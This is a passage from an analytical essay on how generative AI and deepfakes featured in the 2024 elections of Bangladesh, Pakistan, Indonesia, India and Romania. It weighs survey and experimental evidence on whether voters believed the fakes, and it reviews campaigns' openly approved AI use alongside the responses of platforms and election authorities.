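Aman does establish that faking a candidate's withdrawal did not depend on AI. Another independent candidate in Bogura district said that somebody had hacked his Facebook account and used it to announce his withdrawal. In Naogaon-5, a fake account spread a card in which a candidate withdrew and endorsed the ruling party. In Chattagram-8, the fake was a photocard in the style of the broadcaster DBC News. Begum herself complained of a fake account in her name as well as the video. A video may be more convincing than a card,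 but no one has compared them.

In Pakistan, a fake audio clip targeted a whole party shortly before the vote on 8 February 2024. In the clip, former prime minister Imran Khan seemed to tell his supporters to boycott the election. His party, the PTI, denounced it, but Khan was an easy target because he was in prison and could not go on television to deny it. A boycott was also believable because, with its leader in prison, the PTI had lost the right to use its election symbol and its candidates had to stand as independents.

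Independents backed by the PTI still won more seats than any party, so the clip did not keep Khan's voters at home in large numbers. It may have kept some at home, and turnout fell by about four points from 2018, to roughly 48 percent. But the authorities also suspended mobile phone service across the country on polling day, which made it harder for voters to find their polling stations and for parties to organise them. The clip's effect on turnout can't be separated from the effect of that shutdown.

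### What Indonesian voters saw and believed

Indonesia is the only one of the five countries where researchers asked a representative sample of voters about particular deepfakes during the campaign. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports a survey that ISEAS ran with an Indonesian polling organisation. Interviewers visited 2,020 eligible voters in November 2023, before the official campaign, and spoke to 1,919 of them again between 2 and 9 February 2024, days before the vote.

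In the second round, the interviewers played two deepfakes to everyone. One was the fake recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan, whose candidacy Paloh's party backed. The other appeared to show a rival candidate, Prabowo Subianto, giving a speech in Arabic, which would appeal to Muslim voters. He had actually given it in Indonesian.

| | Had seen or heard it before | Thought it really happened |
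|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja sum this up as low exposure and low impact, but I am not sure the exposure was low. Indonesia had about 205 million registered voters, and 23 percent of them is more than 47 million people. In proportion to the electorate, that is about seven times the known views of the Slovak clip. The true figure may be lower, because people misremember what they have seen, especially when an interviewer has just played it to them.

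The belief figures include people who first encountered the clip in the interview, so they don't mean that the Arabic speech fooled 28 percent of voters during the campaign. If people who had already seen it believed it at the same rate as everyone else, it had fooled about 5 percent of the sample before the interview. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for the Paloh recording.

The more a respondent had leaned towards Anies in November, the less likely they were to believe the Paloh recording in February. Supporters of Anies and of the third candidate, Ganjar Pranowo, also tended to doubt the Arabic speech, although this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Because the survey measured preferences three months earlier, the deepfakes cannot have created the loyalty that seemed to explain these beliefs. People with more schooling were also less likely to believe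 either clip. Internet users were more likely to have come across the clips but no more likely to believe them.

The pattern was stronger for stories that didn't involve AI, such as the rumour that Indonesia's banned Communist Party had groomed Ganjar for the presidency. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that people accept what suits them, however good or bad the forgery is. It also weakens the objection that Simon and Altay's mostly American evidence may not apply to voters with weak party ties, such as Indonesians. Muhtadi and Wihardja found that attachment to a particular candidate had the effect that party loyalty has elsewhere.

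The survey tested whether loyalty affects belief, not whether the clips changed anyone's vote. The clips are unlikely to have changed the result, because Prabowo won nearly 59 percent of the vote, more than 30 points ahead of Anies, and needed just over half to avoid a second round. Even if 5 percent of voters had believed the Arabic speech and all of them had chosen Prabowo only because of it, he would still have won in the first round without them.

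### Whether deepfakes persuade more than other fakes

Real elections cannot show how a deepfake compares with the same lie in another form, because voters never encounter both versions under equal conditions. That comparison requires an experiment, and Barari, Lucas and Munger ran the most relevant one, with about 5,750 Americans, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and randomly assigned participants to receive them as deepfake video, audio or text.

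Up to half of the participants found the deepfake video credible, but the text and the audio fooled people about as often, and the video did no more harm to opinions of Warren. Testing only the video would have made it seem that deepfakes deceive half the public. In a second task, participants judged whether videos were real or fake, and they were more likely to call a real clip fake when it embarrassed their own side.

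Other experiments have had similar results. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political videos with their transcripts among more than 7,600 Americans. The videos made people somewhat more inclined to believe that the events shown had happened, but were hardly better than the transcripts at changing their opinions.

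A smaller Dutch study by Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), did find harm to the victim. Among its 278 participants, those who watched a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion thought less of him than those who didn't, but their opinion of his party was no different on average. The study didn't test a false quotation, so it can't show whether one would have hurt him just as much.

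I would trust the comparison between formats more than the absolute numbers. Participants have to watch the clip, they answer questions minutes later, and no rival party replies. Those conditions make all the formats look stronger than they would in a campaign, but they should not favour text over video. A more serious doubt is that these experiments used older tools, and newer, more lifelike deepfakes may have an advantage that earlier ones lacked. All three studies also took place in rich countries. In places where many people get political news by voice message or cannot easily read, audio and video might have an advantage over text that they don't have in America.

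Chain emails carried the Slovak recording along with a transcript, and the video version had subtitles because the sound was so bad. Judging by the experimenters' results, an invented transcript alone might have fooled about as many people. But it might not have made the news in a dozen countries.

### Romania's annulled election

People often cite Romania, where a court annulled a national vote over online manipulation, as the case in which the fears of 2024 came true. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23 percent. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

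Between those dates, the president declassified reports from Romania's intelligence services. The reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, influencers who promoted Georgescu for money without labelling the posts as political advertising, and a single TikTok user who had paid out about $381,000 in a month. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing. The services thought the operation resembled Russian ones.

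The judges' ruling objected to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign and to undeclared funding. But it did not name a deepfake or any other AI-made item that had misled voters, and the intelligence reports described coordinated accounts, hired influencers and hidden money. The videos at the centre of the affair mostly showed Georgescu himself giving his real opinions. AI may have helped to run accounts or write comments, and TikTok's recommendation system is a kind of AI, though not the generative kind that people had warned about. On the public evidence, generative AI played at most a minor part.

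The Romanian case fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distribution is harder than production, since the campaign's backers apparently bought an audience. It also bears on Simon and Altay's claim that a large effect would have shown up as a gap between polls and results. The gap in Romania was well over ten points, and people noticed it within hours, while the gap in Slovakia was about three points.

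The court ruled that the campaign had been unfair, but it did not estimate how many votes the TikTok operation had moved. Georgescu also drew on anger at the established parties, which the far right could exploit without TikTok. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, so his support without the TikTok operation was never tested at the polls.

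## Candidates' own use of AI in Indonesia, India and Pakistan

Campaigns also used AI openly and with the candidate's approval, unlike whoever made the fake recording of Surya Paloh, who hid their work. In Indonesia, far more people knew of the campaigns' AI content than had heard that recording. People who assess the harm AI did in the 2024 elections disagree about whether to count this use. Some consider it ordinary campaigning with a new drawing tool, while others think it misleads voters in a way that no fact-checker can catch.

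### A general as a cartoon

Prabowo Subianto ran for president of Indonesia at 72 as "gemoy", Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. He had run twice before as a fiery nationalist and lost. He once commanded the army's special forces, but the military dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied.

Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) reports that Prabowo's campaign commissioned artists who worked with Midjourney, an American image generator whose guidelines barred political campaigning. One of them, Lusi Yulistia, said she used it only to turn an original photograph into a particular theme. The images showed a doe-eyed, chubby-cheeked Prabowo making Korean-style finger hearts and cradling his cat, Bobby, and they appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers. Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper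 in Jakarta, said the main reason she would vote for Prabowo was that he was *gemoy* (cute).

TikTok, which had 125 million users in Indonesia according to Arab News' *Dance moves and deepfakes*, was the campaign's most important channel. Posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views there, but not all of them were for the cartoon. The tag also covered news, criticism and videos of the real Prabowo dancing awkwardly on stage, which drew millions of views without AI.

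The campaign also let supporters use a website called Fotober2.AI to make pictures of themselves with the candidates at a graduation, on a mountain or over coffee. Prawira, Asy'ari and Alawi (2026), in *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024*, cite a figure of 55 million viewers within 40 days of the launch. A separate platform supplied AI art to 15,000 volunteers, whom the campaign called "cyber troops".

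### The cartoon and the vote

In a January 2024 survey by the pollster Indikator Politik, more than 60 percent of Generation Z voters backed Prabowo, compared with 42 percent of millennials. Tapsell's *The great rebrand* reports another survey from the same month, in which 60 percent of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign and over 70 percent of those liked it. Among people who used TikTok every day, 61.6 percent said they would probably vote for Prabowo, compared with 48 percent of television viewers and 40 percent of daily X users.

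These numbers would look much the same if the campaign had not mattered, though Tapsell reads them as a sign of how much it did. People who already support a candidate tend to like that candidate's slogans, and TikTok's users are young. Young voters had another reason to like Prabowo, his running mate Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the 36-year-old son of President Joko Widodo. ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (2023) noted a significant rise in Prabowo's support among the young just after Gibran joined the ticket, before the official campaign opened on 28 November. Tapsell himself calls the president's backing the most important factor.

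The two-round survey that tested the deepfakes is a better check because it followed the same people from November to February. Lau and Wihardja (2024) used it in *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election* to study the 602 of 1,919 respondents who changed their choice or made one between the two rounds. Prabowo's supporters rose from 875 to 1,048, a net gain of 173. In Lau and Wihardja's table, a net 101 of these came from supporters of Ganjar Pranowo, who belonged to the president's own party. They think many of these voters were loyal to the president and followed his son, Gibran. Gibran had joined Prabowo's ticket before the first interviews, so this explanation works only if the president's supporters took some weeks to change their minds.

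The ratings aren't clear evidence of the cartoon's influence either. Among the voters who moved, 32 percent raised their rating of Prabowo and Gibran's personalities, while 40 percent raised their rating of the pair's policies, which included free school meals. A cuddly image should mainly improve personality ratings, although voters who come to like a man may also warm to his policies. After Lau and Wihardja controlled for income, education and religion, Generation Z voters who moved were more likely than older ones to choose Anies Baswedan. This doesn't rule out the theory that the cartoon won over the young, because many young voters already supported Prabowo in November and had no need to move.

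Among respondents who named a candidate, Prabowo had 49.9 percent in November and 56.1 percent in February, so the campaign as a whole may have helped him avoid a second round. Nobody knows how much of that six-point rise was due to his AI-generated cartoon. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Campaigns* reports from the November interviews that young voters, like older ones, still relied heavily on traditional media and in-person conversations.

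### Suharto and the speech in Arabic

In January 2024 the Golkar party, which backed Prabowo, released AI-generated videos of Suharto urging people to vote for its candidates. Suharto, the strongman who ruled Indonesia until 1998, died in 2008. Golkar's team made his image with the generators Midjourney and Leonardo AI, and his voice with ElevenLabs' cloning software and the team's own technology. The videos carried a notice that AI had generated them, and a party official called them "positive messages".

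Even so, 14.5 percent of respondents in the ISEAS survey thought the speech was authentic, according to Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Slightly more, 17.6 percent, believed the Paloh recording, which somebody had made to deceive. Perhaps labels have little effect, or perhaps some people took the video for old footage, a reasonable guess since Suharto's government had relied on Golkar for decades. Some respondents may also say yes to almost anything an interviewer plays them, in which case both figures are too high.

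The clip of Prabowo speaking Arabic flattered him, but he may not have approved it. Muhtadi and Wihardja found that voters who leaned towards Ganjar were less likely to have come across it, possibly because Ganjar's more pluralist supporters moved in different circles online. They do not identify who made the clip, so it may have been made by an admirer rather than the campaign. Technically, it closely resembles Manoj Tiwari's dubbed videos of 2020. Tiwari had agreed to those, but their viewers were no better informed.

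### Calls, dubbing and dead leaders in India

Indian campaigns used cloned voices mainly to phone voters. A technician fed recordings of a politician into a cloning tool, so the politician did not have to record anything new. A campaign worker wrote a script with a gap for the voter's name. Software then filled the gap from a contact list, generated a separate recording for each person and passed it to an automatic dialler.

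Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the synthetic media maker, told BOOM that cloning ten people's voices would cost less than five dollars. Delivering the calls cost more. One provider, who had worked for a party in Rajasthan, told Outlook India that a personalised call cost about two rupees in a batch of 10,000, or roughly $240 for the batch. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says that AI calls were eight times cheaper than human call centres, while a campaign consultant told The Diplomat (2024) that AI could cut costs by up to 50 times.

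Parties could already automatically send everybody a message that a leader had recorded once, which is a better comparison than either of these. AI adds the voter's name and saves the leader a recording session, which is useful but much less than a fiftyfold improvement.

The volumes are uncertain too. GNET reports more than 50 million AI calls in the two months before voting began in April 2024. At two rupees each, those calls would cost about $1.2 million, and they would reach at most about 5 percent of the nearly 970 million eligible voters. Yet Pasricha (2024) wrote in May, in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*, that AI-made images, audio and video had helped politicians connect directly with "tens of thousands" of voters. The two figures differ roughly a thousandfold, and nobody has published call records that would resolve the difference.

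Some systems could also hold a conversation. Software turns the voter's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and the cloned voice speaks it. Jadoun, who built one, told Tech Policy Press that such agents were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes". He told Sky News about a version that introduces itself as an AI-generated avatar of the leader. This tells voters that they are talking to an AI, but the politician still has not approved what it will say. In Indonesia, Prabowo's campaign had to withdraw a chatbot shortly after launch because it described the state ideology as having seven principles instead of five.

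To dub a speech with AI, a politician films it once, someone translates the text, a synthetic voice reads the translation, and an algorithm adjusts the politician's lips in the video to match. This is useful in a country with as many languages as India.

Parties in the southern state of Tamil Nadu also used AI to recreate dead leaders. According to Index on Censorship, the AIADMK party's official account shared a speech in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, endorsing its current candidates. A technologist, Senthil Nayagam, made a video in which M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, also endorsed candidates. "We accidentally started the trend with this video," Nayagam told Sky News. Everyone who followed politics there knew that both leaders were dead, so the recordings probably fooled few people about their origin, but they could still mislead voters about whom the leaders would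 have supported.

### Imran Khan's cloned voice

Imran Khan had been in prison since August 2023, and the authorities did not let his party, the PTI, hold rallies. On the night of 17 December the party held one online instead, a five-hour broadcast that ended with four minutes of Khan's cloned voice over old footage of him.

According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent shorthand notes out through his lawyers, and the party expanded them in his manner of speaking. ElevenLabs' software then produced the audio from samples of his voice. Deccan Herald's *Jailed Pak ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes* reports that Khan had approved a written version. The speech included praise for the social media team, a complaint that "our people are being kidnapped" and a call for supporters to vote in large numbers.

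A caption shown at intervals identified the voice as AI, based on Khan's notes. But Azhar Mashwani, who handled the party chairman's social media, told Dawn that the start and end were in Khan's real voice, and that the clone was a 60 to 65 percent match, "which made people believe that Mr Khan actually delivered the speech". He seems to have meant this as praise for the software. If he was right, some people believed Khan gave the speech despite the caption, although one listener in Lahore found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange.

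Heinmaa and Schaible note that the party did not label all its AI speeches. It kept using Khan's cloned voice through the campaign and released a victory speech in that voice on 10 February 2024, while official counts were still coming in.

The case for calling this a benefit is strong. The PTI's social media chief, Jibran Ilyas, said the aim was "to get over the suppression", and the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of social media restrictions around the rally. A colleague could have read Khan's notes aloud, but a speech in Khan's voice was more likely to make the news.

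Showing that the clone won votes is much harder. Heinmaa and Schaible, who saw little impact from AI overall, write that social media and AI tools were "key" to the PTI's becoming the largest party. Their claim covers both AI and a large network of volunteers and hashtags that the party had built over years, so it is little evidence of the effect of AI alone. Dawn put the rally's audience at more than 4.5 million, while the Associated Press report in Newsday put it at more than a million. Even the larger number is only 3.5 percent of Pakistan's 128 million voters, and people who watch a five-hour party broadcast have usually already decided how to vote.

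Khan's voice clone also created a problem that labelling could not have prevented. Once supporters were used to hearing his cloned voice, the fake clip in which he called for a boycott would have sounded much like the approved ones. Approved and forged clones differ only in who authorised them, which listeners have to learn from the account that posts the clip.

### Disclosure and consent

Two questions help to sort these cases: whether the audience knew it was AI, and whether the person shown had agreed.

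| Case | Did the audience know? | Did the person shown agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Prabowo's cartoon | Yes, it was plainly not a photograph | Yes |
| Suharto for Golkar | There was a label, but some thought the speech real | No, he was dead |
| Prabowo in Arabic | No | Unknown |
| Indian calls in a politician's voice | Only if the system announced it | Yes, if the politician was the client |
| Dead leaders in Tamil Nadu | Anyone who knew of the death did | No |
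| Khan's rally speech | There was a caption, but some may have thought it real | Yes, at least to the text |
| Khan's fake boycott call | No | No |

Disclosure protects the audience and consent protects the person shown, so a use of AI can meet one standard and fail the other. A politician who orders 10,000 undisclosed AI calls in their own voice has consented, but the calls still mislead voters into believing the politician rang them. Parties tend to treat their own permission as enough when they recreate dead leaders. That is doubtful, because a party has an obvious interest in what its late leader is made to say.

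Nobody defends the fake boycott call, which fails on both counts. Prabowo's cartoon passes on both but has drawn some of the sharpest criticism of any AI use in these elections, so its critics must be objecting to something other than deception about AI or the misuse of someone's face.

### A picture that states nothing false

One defence of candidates' use of AI is that politicians have always paid people to make them look nicer than they are. Yose Rizal, an Indonesian consultant who said he had sold an AI campaign tool to 700 legislative candidates, told Reuters that his clients most wanted to seem "humble" and "religious". Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) makes the same argument about India, where campaigns mostly used AI for typical political activities, including mudslinging.

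Kapoor and Narayanan's test of what an item would have cost without AI also supports the defence. An illustrator could have drawn a chubby Prabowo in an afternoon, and his rivals hired illustrators. Anies's campaign refused to use AI images. Ganjar's team bought a picture of its candidates from an artist, reportedly for enough to cover college tuition, and put it on a billboard in Yogyakarta. Prawira and colleagues add that Prabowo's AI art provoked a hashtag campaign, #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"), from people who thought it ugly and unfair to artists. AI may have saved Prabowo's campaign a few fees while losing it some goodwill.

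The expensive part was showing the picture widely. Tapsell cites an estimate that Prabowo spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals, much of it on influencers, posters and giant screens. Tapsell's leading example of the same strategy abroad is the 2022 campaign of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the former dictator's son, who won the Philippine presidency six months before ChatGPT came out.

Tapsell argues that the cartoon misleads without making any claim a fact-checker could rate. He calls the method "toxic positivity" because the campaign was so relentlessly cheerful that criticism came to seem rude. Millions of young voters were not yet born when Prabowo lost his military commission, and he gave them few chances to learn about it. He avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might have asked, and was the only candidate not to answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. When activists released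 *Dirty Vote*, a two-hour film about election fraud, in the last days before the vote, his team called it slander.

Prabowo's conduct supports this serious complaint about money, evasion and a short public memory, but the evidence for it has little to do with AI. Nearly all of Tapsell's article would still hold if the campaign had used a human cartoonist. An Indonesian advocacy group, TAPP, nevertheless went to the Constitutional Court over AI-altered images in campaigns, and the court later ruled against excessive manipulation of candidates' pictures.

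AI made more of a difference than it did with the cartoon when campaigns produced something separate for each voter, such as a selfie with the candidate or a call that used the voter's name. No illustrator could have drawn millions of graduation pictures. But the evidence that this personalized material persuaded anyone comes mostly from the people who sold it.

Researchers could test the complaint about the cartoon fairly cheaply. They could show each young Indonesian in a study a randomly chosen image of Prabowo, either a photograph, a hand-drawn cartoon or the Midjourney one, and ask what they think of him and whether they want to know more about his past. If both cartoons softened opinions equally, the harm would come from the flattery. If only the AI version did, people who defend its use would have to explain why.

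## What platforms and election bodies did

Technology companies and election bodies responded to the warnings of 2023 with pledges, labels, takedown rules and, in a few countries, prison terms. These measures are one obvious explanation for why 2024 was quieter than forecast. Meta's security staff claimed some of the credit as early as May, when Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Adversarial Threat Report* that the industry's existing defences against covert campaigns "appear effective" against AI as well. If they are right, the calm depends on those defences staying in place. Alternatively, the harm may have been small despite weak defences, because few forgers used AI or few voters cared what they made.

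### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, executives from eight companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced a voluntary pact against AI fakes. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*, twelve others joined at the launch, including Elon Musk's X. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

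The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers only convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake a candidate, an election official or another important figure, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It excludes AI-written text and cheapfakes, although it acknowledges that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes. It also exempts models meant mainly for businesses. Platforms promised to look only for content "intended for public distribution", which leaves out private WhatsApp groups. Of the 157 falsehoods that fact-checkers debunked around Bangladesh's election, only the three deepfakes would clearly have qualified.

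The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. develop watermarks and other ways to mark or recognise AI content
2. assess their models for election risks
3. try to detect deceptive content on their platforms
4. try to respond to it appropriately
5. share tools and warning signs with each other
6. tell the public what they were doing
7. consult civil society groups and academics
8. support public education

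The companies committed only to "seeking to" detect fakes, and said their response "may include" a label. A platform could therefore find a fake, weigh it against free expression and take no action without breaking its commitment.

A year later, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the signatories' progress in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Its review drew on three opportunities they had to report: a letter from the American senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website and a request from the institute. Eighty-five percent replied to Warner, but fewer than half used either of the other two opportunities, and only twelve replied to the institute. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

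Some answers gave little detail. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe how they looked for it. Google gave more detail and cited its €25 million contribution to a global fact-checking fund. The institute praised six companies for replying on all three occasions, but not Meta, whose apps carried most of the fakes described so far.

This audit graded how well companies reported their work, not how well they protected elections. The institute had to accept what companies wrote because the accord gave outsiders no right to inspect anything and set no common measures. A company could do excellent work and score badly because of a careless letter, or do poor work and score well. When the companies signed the accord, the Brennan Center pointed out that it lacked a reporting requirement and benchmarks. Just Security, an American law and policy journal,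 also criticised the lack of benchmarks as the accord's commitments were about to expire at the end of 2024. The conference organisers held a further discussion in Munich in February 2025, but it did not bind the companies to anything.

The accord's timing is a stronger reason to doubt that it explains the quiet year. The companies signed it two days after Indonesia voted, eight days after Pakistan and almost six weeks after Bangladesh. Of the five countries, only India voted while it was in effect.

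### Meta's rule on manipulated media

Meta already had its own rule, from 2020. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined it in February 2024. The rule applied only to AI-made video that showed people saying things they had not said, so it did not cover the Slovak recording, a fake conversation played over still photographs. Meta did not answer a request to take the clip down, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*.

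The Board's case was about a video edited without AI so that President Biden seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board agreed that the rule did not cover this video, but thought the rule made little sense. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Board recommended extending the rule to audio and to fake actions as well as fake words, regardless of how the media was made. It also recommended that Meta label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

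Meta accepted most of this in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, published on 5 April 2024. It planned to begin labelling in May and, in July, to stop removing items solely because they were manipulated, according to ZDNET's *Meta promises to better label AI-generated videos, images, and audio*. India voted from 19 April to 1 June, so the labelling was due to begin during its election.

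Meta's new rule covers more content than its 2020 rule but is milder. If the 2020 rule had covered audio, Meta could have removed the Slovak clip. Under the new rule, it would normally label the clip, as Facebook did in 2023. So even if the Slovak case shows that the old rule failed, the new one would probably not have done much better.

Bangladesh is a better test of enforcement because the rule covered the fakes there. The two deepfakes showed women candidates announcing withdrawals they had never announced, and they still spread on Facebook on the eve of the vote. In Bangladesh, such a rule helps only if someone who understands Bangla notices the video and acts within hours.

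Labels also had early problems. Meta's software at first put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched, because editing tools left the same technical markers as image generators. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info". Čejková traces in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* how the company gradually dropped explicit references to removing AI-generated misinformation. Its misinformation standards now mention AI only where they require users to disclose realistic AI-made images, video or audio.

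### Networks and accounts that companies closed

Meta's most important action in any of the five countries was against fake accounts in Bangladesh, and AI played no visible part in the case. Franklin and colleagues report that Meta removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that people used fake accounts together to mislead others about who they were. Some Pages posed as real or invented news organisations, and a few used the name of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party while attacking it. Meta's investigators found links to individuals associated with the ruling Awami League and with the Center for Research and Information, a non-profit in Bangladesh.

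About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages, though some of them may have been fake. The same document describes networks from China, Croatia, Iran and Israel, none of which had more than a few thousand followers. Meta's general statement that it caught many campaigns before they built an audience is fair for those four but clearly wrong for Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi network had spent only about $60 on advertisements, so checks on political advertising would have had little effect on it.

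Meta announced on 29 May, almost five months after the election, that it had removed the network, but did not say when it had done so. Bangladeshi voters did not learn of the network in time to use the information.

The government rejected the finding. In Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, 'affiliation' with ruling party*, the minister Mohammad Ali Arafat complained that Meta had not explained how the people behind the accounts were involved with the party and had given no specific evidence. The Dhaka Tribune reported that the Awami League also accused Facebook of failing for years to stop hate speech in Bangladesh. Arafat's complaint about evidence is fair, because Meta published its conclusion without the data behind it. But Meta had no obvious reason to falsely accuse the governing party of a large market, and the Pages' content consistently favoured that party.

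AI developers closed accounts too. Meta traced a network of 510 Facebook accounts that posted about the war in Gaza to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and thought AI had probably written some of the network's comments. At about the same time, OpenAI reported that people linked to STOIC had used its models, and that in May they had begun to produce comments criticising India's ruling party and praising the opposition. OpenAI stopped this activity within a day of its start. In October 2024 it said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year, including accounts that produced comments about Rwanda's election. Most of the operations had attracted little or no attention.

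These reports are the best available evidence of how covert operators used commercial chatbots, but a company can describe only the operators it catches. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer has no account for the company to close. If most operations had no audience when OpenAI found them, closing their accounts prevented little harm that year, though it may have kept some from growing.

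### Effort outside the United States

AI companies did the most to prevent misuse in the countries where they are based. ElevenLabs, whose software the parties of Imran Khan and Suharto used, barred users from cloning certain voices, beginning with those of candidates in the United States and Britain. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the US election. Midjourney, whose software generated Prabowo's cartoon face, never signed the Munich accord. It began to block images of Biden and Trump in March 2024, a month after the Indonesian election.

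Meta can answer part of this criticism, since Clegg listed Bangladesh, Indonesia, India and Pakistan among the countries whose elections it ran operations centres for. But he did not say how many people worked in each centre, or how many spoke Bangla, Urdu or Javanese. *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord*, published by Free Press on the day of the Munich announcement, argued that more technology would not be enough and that companies needed staff who could moderate content in the languages people used. None of the accord's eight steps mentions staffing.

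The people who checked on the accord also focused mostly on the United States. A US senator wrote one of the letters and an American institute wrote another, but nobody of comparable standing asked the 27 companies what they had done in Bangladesh.

The most useful protection for India and Bangladesh may be WhatsApp's forwarding limits, which had nothing to do with AI. Since January 2019, users could forward a message to at most five chats at once, and since April 2020, they could forward heavily forwarded messages to only one chat at a time. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this as making any message harder to spread widely. Because the limits apply regardless of content, they work equally well in any language and need no detector, but they also slow genuine news as much as lies.

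### India's three hours

On 6 May 2024, the Election Commission of India told parties not to publish deepfakes, and to remove any from their accounts within three hours of being notified. Its notice, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), also told them to warn the person responsible and to report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. Two of the election's seven phases of voting were already over, and the third was the next day.

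The Commission worded the notice as an order, but it had little force of its own. It relied on existing laws, including the Information Technology Act, the criminal code and the Representation of the People Acts, and on the Model Code of Conduct, which parties follow by agreement. Darapaneni and colleagues note that neither this advisory nor an earlier one from the IT ministry to platforms had statutory force in 2024. A politician who spread a defamatory deepfake could already face prosecution. The Commission added a deadline but no penalty for missing it.

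The advisory was also aimed at parties, so it could not reach anonymous forgers. The three hours to remove a fake began only when somebody complained. If a party posted one at 8 p.m. and a rival reported it at midnight, the party had until 3 a.m. to take it down, and the evening audience would already have seen it.

India has since gone further. In January 2025 the Commission asked parties to label AI-made campaign material. In October 2025 it required the labels to take up at least a tenth of the visible area, or of an audio clip's length. It issued the order under its constitutional powers over elections and kept it in force until further notice, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI generated content in political campaigns* (2025). In March 2026, before five assembly elections, it also required parties, candidates and private individuals to get political advertisements,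 including those on social media, approved in advance, according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026).

Binding national rules followed on 20 February 2026. Platforms must now label AI-made content prominently and attach permanent markers of its origin. They must also obey a government or court order to remove unlawful material within three hours, down from 36. Minister Jitin Prasada confirmed the new deadline to parliament in August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The ministry dropped the tenth-of-the-screen standard from these rules, so India's one precise measure remains only in the Election Commission's advisory, which sets no penalty.

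The results so far are hard to interpret. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reports action on more than 11,000 posts and links in the five weeks to 19 April. That total covers breaches of the code of conduct, threats to public order and false stories about polling, whether people or AI made them, so it is not a count of deepfakes. "Action" also includes rebuttals as well as removals. Fact-checkers at The Quint found at least 19 unlabelled AI-made election videos between January and April. That is a small number, but several were on official party accounts, which were the easiest for the Commission to monitor.

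### Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil

Indonesia had no election rule on AI when it voted in February 2024. A lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, had already asked the Constitutional Court for one. The court first heard the case on 21 December 2023 and ruled on 2 January 2025, more than ten months after the vote.

According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), candidates must now use pictures of themselves that are original, recent and not "excessively" manipulated with AI. The judges reasoned that misleading pictures make it harder for voters to make an informed choice. They did not define "excessively", and they refused to write a more detailed rule for campaign material because that would mean creating new law. The court's interpretation of the election law still stands, and the next national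 elections are due in 2029.

The ruling might have stopped Prabowo's campaign from using his cartoon as an official portrait. It would not have covered the fake recording of Surya Paloh, which an unknown forger made, or Golkar's video of Suharto, who was not a candidate. The judges rejected another request in the same petition, made while the sitting president's son was running for vice-president, to stop presidents and ministers from campaigning for their relatives.

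South Korea had the strictest rules. From 29 January 2024, its election law banned campaigning with realistic AI-made video, images or sound in the 90 days before a vote, even if the material was labelled. Violators faced up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $37,000). The National Election Commission counted 388 violations before the parliamentary election of 10 April. The ban still applied in the presidential election of June 2025.

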